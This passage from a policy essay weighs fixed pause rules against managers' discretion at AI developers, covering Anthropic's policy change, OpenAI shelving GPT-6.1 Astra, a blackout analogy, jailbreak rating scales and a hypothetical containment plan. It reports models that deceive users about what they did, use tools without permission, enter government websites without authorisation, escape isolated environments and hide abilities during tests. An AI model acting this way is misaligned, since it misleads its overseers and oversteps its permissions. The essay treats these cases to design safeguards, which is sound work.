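Nobody has measured *d* for AI developers. The presidents who kept certifying Pakistan show that it can be high when stopping has serious drawbacks, but Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's managers had made reasonable decisions under similar pressure. Discretion can also produce a response that no rule called for, such as the US export order of June 2026, and the model does not include that kind of mistake.

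The model also leaves out deterrence. Miller found that the threat of sanctions stopped some countries from starting nuclear programmes, and a known rule may likewise make a developer prepare early. If that benefit is worth 1 per trigger in the main example, the break-even *d* falls to 12.5%. If people instead game the rule by avoiding tests or rewriting definitions because they fear it, and this does harm worth 1 per trigger, the break-even *d* rises to 37.5%. The worst gaming prevents the trigger from going off, so the model leaves out that harm.

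The third omission is how rivals respond. A pause may persuade them to slow down, or it may let a less careful company take the lead. Anthropic's argument for changing its policy in 2026 depended heavily on which is more likely.

### The dispute over Anthropic's policy change

Anthropic gave three main reasons for no longer promising to pause. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher protections so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

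A rule can still work when test results are ambiguous. A company can act when it can no longer rule out a danger, as Anthropic did in May 2025 and OpenAI did in August 2026. This standard produces more false alarms, which are tolerable if the response is an extra filter but much less so if it is a pause of several years. An ambiguous result is therefore a good reason for a milder response. Ambiguity also makes it harder for one company's test to convince other companies and governments, which Anthropic once hoped would happen.

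The political argument has weakened since February. Karnofsky expected a company that paused alone to look deluded and alarmist, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire staff. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. OpenAI has also said that it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's own pauses, however, lasted only weeks and followed incidents that outsiders could see. A company that paused for a year because of an ambiguous test might still get the reception Karnofsky feared.

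Anthropic illustrated how hard the requirements were by citing RAND's fifth and highest security level, which RAND called "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the next security standard in the old policy corresponded to RAND's fourth level, so the example overstates the difficulty of the next step. Karnofsky also doubted that defences against theft by governments could be ready in time without a pause, and this is harder to dismiss. If he was right, a believable threat of a pause could not have got the protections ready in time, so the main benefit in Kydland and Prescott's argument disappears.

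The plausibility of Anthropic's claim that it would lose its ability to do safety research depends on how long the pause lasts and how much work it stops. During a pause of a few weeks, a company can keep studying the models it has, and OpenAI prioritised safety work in August. After two years without a new model, Anthropic would probably have lost much of its revenue, and its researchers would be studying systems well behind those of its rivals. The claim is therefore plausible for the kind of pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy would require, but it is a poor reason to avoid short pauses or pauses that stop only capability research.

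Another weakness of this argument is that any developer could make it. A critic replying to Karnofsky pointed out that companies aren't careful or careless by nature. If a careful developer speeds up to keep pace with a careless one, it is no longer clear why it would be better for the careful one to lead.

Karnofsky's broadest argument for discretion is that he doubts he could define the circumstances in which pausing alone would be right well enough to commit a company to them, though he thinks some could exist. They depend on politics and on who would find the evidence convincing. He has a private document on what they might be, which he said he might adapt for publication. A private list can help managers decide well, but it can't prompt staff to prepare or rivals to reciprocate, because they don't know what is on it.

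The critics mainly argued that a commitment was never real if the company drops it when it starts to constrain them. If Anthropic could change the policy whenever its leaders disliked the result, they said, then it would pause only if its leaders wanted to. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major changes. He was also surprised by how few critics could say exactly who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of those promises.

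The timing supports the critics. When Anthropic changed the policy, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the change, the company said it had met the threshold for AI research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since the change, so the old policy might not have applied that day. But under it, the company would soon have had to pause, use its escape clause or amend the policy under much greater pressure.

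Still, "never" is too strong. By Karnofsky's account, the old policy produced stronger filters, and in 2025 the company accepted the burden of stricter protections without proof that they were needed. In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's terms, the company had made a partial commitment, which held while the burden was moderate. People who had treated the commitment as certain had the most reason to complain.

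Williams and Freund, who wrote their assessment for the research organisation GovAI, started out rather negative about the change and became more positive. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. In their view the company had three options:

1. It could keep the promise and pause, fall behind and, as it saw things, lose its ability to do safety research.
2. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.
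3. It could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead.

They preferred the third, but they agreed with the critics that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. They also thought that Anthropic could have committed to more, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, and that it should have been pushing harder for regulation if the real problem was that no company could act alone.

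Their preference for honesty is reasonable, since a promise that nobody expects the company to keep brings few of the benefits of a rule. But the list omits narrower promises, such as to pause briefly, or to halt capability research while safety work continues. Anthropic later introduced a limited version with its 14-day wait, which suggests that in February it had other options besides a pause that might last years and no general promise to pause.

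### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after a report in The Wall Street Journal earlier that day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the new model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but also more deceptive and more likely to act without asking permission. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

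None of these accounts mentions a published threshold that required OpenAI to hold the model back. Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking ability, but the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra concerned honesty and obedience. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns after internal tests, and the company gave up a release that was only days or weeks away. OpenAI therefore seems to have used judgement to catch a problem that the hacking threshold was not designed to catch.

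A different fixed rule might also have caught it, such as a promise by OpenAI not to release any model that scores worse than its predecessor on tests of deception. The rule would be simple, and outsiders could check compliance if the company published the scores. Its drawback, common to simple rules, is that it would also block a model that was slightly worse on one test and much safer in every other way.

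We can't tell from this case how often OpenAI's judgement is right. To estimate *d*, an outsider would also need to know which models the company released when it should have held them back, and the company doesn't announce those mistakes. The decision also may not have been purely discretionary, because Jain's "bar" may have been a score that OpenAI had fixed privately before the tests.

The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company under that much scrutiny has good reasons to be careful, and might decide differently when it is under less.

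OpenAI also gave up relatively little. Astra was already available to customers, and the company planned to concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable than the one it had shelved. Skipping one release is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers would do if stopping meant giving up far more.

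## How can a response be designed to keep safeguards working?

The less harm a response does when it backfires, the stronger the case for a fixed rule over managers' judgement. In the main break-even example, a response that backfires causes a loss of 10, and the rule does better than managers if they wrongly carry on in more than 25% of the cases where they should stop. If a better design cut the loss to 4, that figure would fall to 10%.

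Safety engineers have long faced the problem that switching a machine off doesn't always make it safe. A pilot can't protect an aircraft by stopping its engines in mid-air. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, so the cooling system has to keep running. Engineers therefore decide for each part whether it should stop or keep working.

### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Some places had no electricity for two days. Equipment meant to protect the grid had helped spread the failure.

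A protective relay disconnects a power line when its measurements indicate a fault, such as a short circuit, that could destroy equipment. Some lines also have backup relays, which respond to faults well beyond their own line in case the relay nearest the fault fails. A backup relay normally waits a second or two to give the nearer relay time to act.

That afternoon several lines in Ohio failed after touching untrimmed trees, and their load shifted to the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a backup relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, which carried power into northern Ohio. The line was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that the relay's measurements resembled those of a distant short circuit. The relay worked as designed, but the line had no fault, so this was a false trip. The load shifted again, and within five minutes relays of this kind had disconnected another 13 important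 lines. By 16:13 much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario had lost power.

The investigators concluded that these relays had greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they had not caused it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. Operators could have used that time to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

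But automatic responses also limited the damage. Automatic load-shedding helped to keep most of New England supplied. The investigators' modelling suggested that automatic load-shedding for low voltage, which northeast Ohio lacked, might have prevented some of the later overloads. Shedding load reduced the strain on the grid, whereas disconnecting an overloaded line moved the strain to neighbouring lines.

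An AI developer can ask the same question about a pause. Stopping a model that is attacking other computers removes a danger, but stopping one that monitors fifty others moves that work to a weaker monitor. But a developer usually has hours to decide, while the relays had seconds, so it can more easily choose what to leave running.

### How many tests should agree?

The relay on the Sammis-Star line acted on its own measurements. Engineers can reduce errors by installing several detectors and requiring some of them to agree. Suppose each test of an AI model has a 5% chance of tripping if the model is harmless and a 5% chance of failing to trip if it is dangerous, and that the tests' errors are independent.

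If the developer acts when either of two tests is positive, it avoids a false trip only when both tests are right, so the chance of one is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. It misses a real danger only when both are wrong, which has a chance of 0.05² = 0.25%. Requiring both tests to be positive reverses these figures. If the developer runs three tests and acts when at least two are positive, the chance of either error is

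3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

| The developer acts if | False trips | Missed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Its only test is positive | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two tests is positive | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Both of two tests are positive | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| At least two of three tests are positive | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The low figures in the last row hold only if the tests err independently. The backup relays in 2003 each measured a different line, but engineers had set them in similar ways, so the same conditions made them all respond wrongly. AI tests can share weaknesses too. A model that recognises when it is being tested might hide its abilities in all three tests. A model might also score too well on several public tests if their answers were in its training data.

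If a fifth of each test's errors come from a shared cause that makes all three tests wrong at once, the chance of error under the two-of-three rule doubles to about 1.5%. It rises to 2.7% if half the errors have a shared cause, and to 5% if all of them do, which is the same as using only one test.

When OpenAI tested Astra, the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts check whether Astra could break into a well-defended browser and operating system, which it could. These different kinds of evidence are more useful than three similar benchmarks. However, OpenAI oversaw all of this work, so outside testers using their own methods would add more independence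 than another internal test.

A developer can also match the response to the number of positive tests. With two tests, it could tighten monitoring and access after one positive result and stop work after two. A harmless model would then have a 9.5% chance of triggering the mild response and only a 0.25% chance of triggering the stop. A dangerous model would have a 90.25% chance of triggering the stop, a 9.5% chance of triggering the mild response and a 0.25% chance of triggering neither. This works well if the mild response causes little disruption and gives the developer time to run a third test.

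### Choosing what to stop

Researchers had worked out milder alternatives to withdrawing a model well before the cutoffs of 2026. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, adapted methods from cybersecurity for AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They described five kinds of response, which a developer can combine:

- blocking particular users or groups
- limiting how often people can use the model
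- removing or filtering some of its abilities
- prohibiting particular uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutting the model down.

A hypothetical case shows how a developer might limit the scale of attacks without withdrawing its model. A company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model, which makes it practical for customers to run agents for long periods. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be stealing secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It contacts other safety-critical customers about alternatives, and removes the restriction months later, after it has identified the attackers and added protections.

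Graded responses have two main drawbacks. They work only while the developer controls access, so they are no use against someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights. They also make it easy for managers under commercial pressure to look responsible by choosing the mildest option and sticking to it. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers set specific thresholds for responding. A developer could also state in advance what would trigger a stronger response, such as a second successful attack.

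Inside a company, it often makes sense for a stop to cover specific activities rather than the whole model. A model with Astra's skills is most dangerous when it can run code and has a possible route to other systems. If a rule stops only that combination, researchers can still question the model without tools or study its internal activity. A rule that names the model would stop this research too, but would not stop a sister model with the same skills.

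Defining a stop by activity requires an accurate list of everything the developer is running, and OpenAI took weeks to review and move its workloads. The developer also has to trust the barriers that isolate its runs. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from environments that were supposed to be isolated, so a rule that exempted isolated runs would have exempted the runs they escaped from.

Filters on released models have a related difficulty. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's hacking filters should block. The list prohibits developing malware, for example, but classes log analysis and incident response as benign. The Hugging Face investigation would have been benign under this list, though Hugging Face did not say whose filters had blocked it. The list also blocks penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic can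 better verify who is asking. Anthropic acknowledged that legitimate and harmful requests of this kind differ in who makes them and with what authority.

A developer can partly solve this by setting stricter limits for some users than for others. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Most users avoid the stricter limits, but a defender whose work makes their account look suspicious will have more requests refused than before.

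### Will ordinary research be relabelled as safety work?

The simplest way to protect safety research, monitoring and incident response from a pause is to exempt them. But teams could then describe ordinary research as safety work. This is a serious problem even if everyone is honest, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more profitable.

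The label doesn't show that the work is safe, either. ExploitGym tested dangerous abilities, which most people would call safety work, so a general exemption for safety evaluations would have covered the runs that broke into Hugging Face.

An exemption can instead depend on conditions that somebody can check. The developer could require that exempt work

- runs only in an environment that has passed the latest security tests
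- has a named person responsible for it and a complete log
- stays within a fixed share of the company's computing power
- produces no weights or training methods for use in products until the pause ends.

The last condition weakens the incentive to relabel ordinary research as exempt, because a product team would gain computing power but could not use the results straight away. The limit on computing power restricts the damage relabelling can do. If exempt work may use up to 10% of the company's research computing and 30% of that computing goes to relabelled ordinary research, at most 3% of the total goes to research that should have stopped.

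Outside reviewers could also inspect a random tenth of the exempt projects. If a company had relabelled 20 projects, reviewers would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one, but only a 10% chance if it had relabelled just one. These figures assume that reviewers can recognise ordinary research that has been relabelled, which is optimistic.

The conditions can also hinder real safety work. A 10% limit may be too low if testing a new security system takes many runs of a large model. The ban on using results could delay a training method that makes the model more honest, even though the developer may need such a method before it can restart. Somebody must be able to approve exceptions for such results.

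Anthropic's 14-day wait bans only capability research, so safety researchers don't need an exemption. Teams might still relabel capability research to avoid the ban. A narrow ban like this suits a short delay on a model that is unlikely to attack anyone. When the model itself may be dangerous, it is safer to stop risky activities by default and list the exemptions, even though some useful work will have to wait.

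Monitoring and incident response are easier to exempt than safety research because they are easier to recognise and the staff who do them don't usually produce new models. The main exception is when the model under suspicion does the monitoring.

### Testing the substitutes

A plan that depends on an older model should include a test of how well that model performs the task. For monitoring, a developer can run the older and current monitors on the same records and compare the results.

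In the earlier example of a company with two dangerous sessions a day, the current monitor detected 90% of them and missed 0.2 a day on average. Suppose a test shows that the older monitor detects 70%. During a pause, the company would miss 0.6 a day if nothing else changed. To keep missing only 0.2 a day, it would have to run a third as many sessions. A company that has measured this can put the reduction in its plan.

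Hugging Face relied on AI to detect and investigate the July break-in. Language models sorted its security alerts, and a pattern across those alerts revealed the attack. A company in that position needs a tested substitute for both jobs. It has to pay for staff time as well as computers, because staff have to repeat the tests whenever the company changes its models or systems.

Rehearsals can reveal problems that testing a model on its own can't. During a four-hour drill, for example, a developer could take the strongest model away from the monitoring team and count how many alerts staff cleared within 30 minutes. The drill briefly weakens the company's defences, so it is safer to start with a small part of the traffic. Staff who know the date may also prepare, which would make the results better than they would be in a real emergency.

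The drill should include people outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, distinguished information sharing from incident reporting in slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Developers, researchers and governments share safety information continuously, while an incident report is a formal notice to an authority. A developer that pauses needs to do both. If its model has escaped through a flaw in widely used software, its rivals may have the same flaw, and somebody needs to tell them because the pause won't protect them.

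### When should work restart, and who can make exceptions?

An automatic restart also went wrong during the blackout. Most faults on power lines are temporary, so equipment often reconnects them almost immediately. One line in Michigan reconnected within a second, but the electrical cycles at its two ends were by then badly out of step, and it disconnected again. The investigators found no evidence that this caused damage, but they suggested studying whether such lines need a device that allows reconnection only when the two ends match closely enough.

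A pause needs a restart condition based on whether the original problem has been fixed. After a model escapes its environment, for example, the developer might require that skilled testers fail to break out of the repaired environment, that monitoring covers every run with tools, and that a small training run shows no repeat of the behaviour. The developer should write these conditions before an emergency, when managers don't yet know which ones will be inconvenient. The plan must also allow the tests these conditions require, including any that need the paused model.

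The condition for lifting a stop may be impossible to meet, or may never be written. The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research still had no end date after its deadline passed. One remedy is to let a broad stop expire after a week and leave a narrower one in place, unless managers renew the broad stop and publish their reasons. This keeps the dangerous activity halted while requiring managers to justify stopping everything else.

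Managers can be tempted to use an escape clause too easily, so outsiders, such as government testers or an independent panel, could decide whether to use it. They would need to understand confidential evidence, answer quickly even at a weekend, and have little to gain from either answer. Such people are hard to find. METR depends on developers for access, and a government may have issued the order itself. When Britain asked for an exemption in June, it had to ask the government that had imposed the cutoff.

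Outsiders may also be too cautious, since people would blame them for a disaster but rarely for a late safety result. As a compromise, managers could exempt urgent safety or defensive work immediately, for up to 48 hours, while outsiders review the decision. Safety staff then wouldn't have to wait for a meeting, though a manager could abuse the exemption once before the reviewers found out. Exemptions for products would need approval first.

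### Anthropic's scale for rating bypasses

The dispute over Fable 5 showed how hard it is to choose a proportionate response when people disagree about how serious a problem is. On 30 June 2026, the day the export order ended, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's scale has four parts:

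1. **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
2. **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
3. **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

In a more detailed draft from July, reviewers add up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated level 0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

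Anthropic illustrated the draft with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A bypass that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. The same bypass would receive a zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Rating a bypass this way is sensible because it measures what the attacker gains. On Anthropic's evidence, the three-word request that alarmed the government would have scored at or near zero for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work. Officials using the scale would have had little reason to order a cutoff. But they might reasonably have worried about what else the request could unlock, and a zero for capability gain, the first part of the scale, would have ended the rating before anyone considered the bypass's breadth.

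Another drawback of comparing a model with its rivals is that the capability gain from a bypass falls as other models improve, even if the attacks it allows do as much damage as ever. If every developer released a model that could break into banks, no bypass of these models would score highly. The scale can therefore help to decide whether withdrawing one model would achieve anything, but it can't measure how dangerous the whole industry has become.

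Adding the scores can also give very different bypasses the same total. One may give experts a severe new ability but be narrow and very hard to find, while another is easy and public but gives attackers little. Reviewers may raise the level of the severe bypass but can't lower the level of the easy one, so the draft allows more false trips in exchange for fewer missed ones.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* shows how much a score depends on its designers' choices. 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding bypasses, scores each technique from 0 to 10. Up to four points depend on how many companies and models the technique affects, and the rest on how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the answers are. A technique that works on every company's models scores higher than an otherwise equal one that works on a single model. Anthropic's draft would give the first technique a low rating if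 all those models could already do the same work without it.

The most important question is who assigns the score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit he leads that tests models for many developers before release. He reports that developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are, decide alone how long a repair should take and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would give both sides the same terms for these disputes, but it wouldn't settle them if the developer still made the final decision.

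Other companies have taken up the idea. OpenAI said on 1 September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft, which seems to have developed into an industry proposal in a little over four months.

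A rating doesn't determine the response. Anthropic promised to begin temporary repairs immediately for the most severe bypasses, for example if attackers were using one to devastate a power grid. Governments have made no similar promise about when they would or wouldn't withdraw a model. An agreement that a low rating can never justify a general cutoff would do more to prevent another order like the one in June than a more precise rating formula. The scale covers only people who get past a model's safeguards, so it would not have applied to the July break-in, where the models acted without an outside attacker.

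### An illustrative response to a critical hacking finding

The following plan is hypothetical. A company is training a new model, its staff already use an early version, and 50 vetted security teams have begun to try it. Two different kinds of test suggest that the model can break into well-defended systems without human help. The company has no sign that the model has attacked anyone or been stolen.

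| Work | Stop | Continue under conditions | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Large runs, and any run with a possible route to the internet | Small runs to test repairs, in an isolated and monitored environment | Older models for product work |
| Safety experiments | Experiments with tools outside the isolated environment | Questions without tools; containment tests with a limit on computing and no use of the results in products | An older model for failures that it also shows |
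| Monitoring | The new model's checks on itself and its copies | Its checks on other models, without tools and with a second monitor reviewing a sample | An older monitor that staff have tested, with fewer sessions if it misses more |
| Outside testing | Copies of the weights on testers' own computers | Named testers, including foreign institutes, working in the company's isolated environment | Stored transcripts until access is ready |
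| Defensive users | New accounts, and features for building attacks | Existing vetted teams searching their own software for flaws, with full logs | An older model for everyone else, and a downloadable one for emergencies |

In the first hour, the manager on duty would stop the activities in the second column and switch the monitoring team to its substitutes. Within a day, staff would move the most urgent safety experiments and contact outside testers. After a week, the broad stop on training would narrow unless managers renewed it. Large runs would restart only after outside testers had tried and failed to break out of the new environment.

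Letting the 50 security teams continue is the most debatable choice, because an intruder could take over one of their accounts. If the company learned that somebody had stolen an account but couldn't tell which one, it would have to suspend all 50 and move the teams to the older model.

The plan also depends heavily on the isolated environment. In the example near the beginning, a complete pause left a total risk of 5 in 1,000. Suppose this plan leaves 3.5 in 1,000 if the isolation works, but 20.5 if it fails because a model escapes during the work that continues. If *x* is the probability that the isolation fails, the plan is better than a complete pause when

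3.5 + 17*x* < 5,

which means that *x* must be below about 9%. A company whose models have just escaped from another isolated environment can't claim that much confidence. It should stop every run with tools first, as OpenAI largely did in July, and start using the third column only after testers have checked the repairs.
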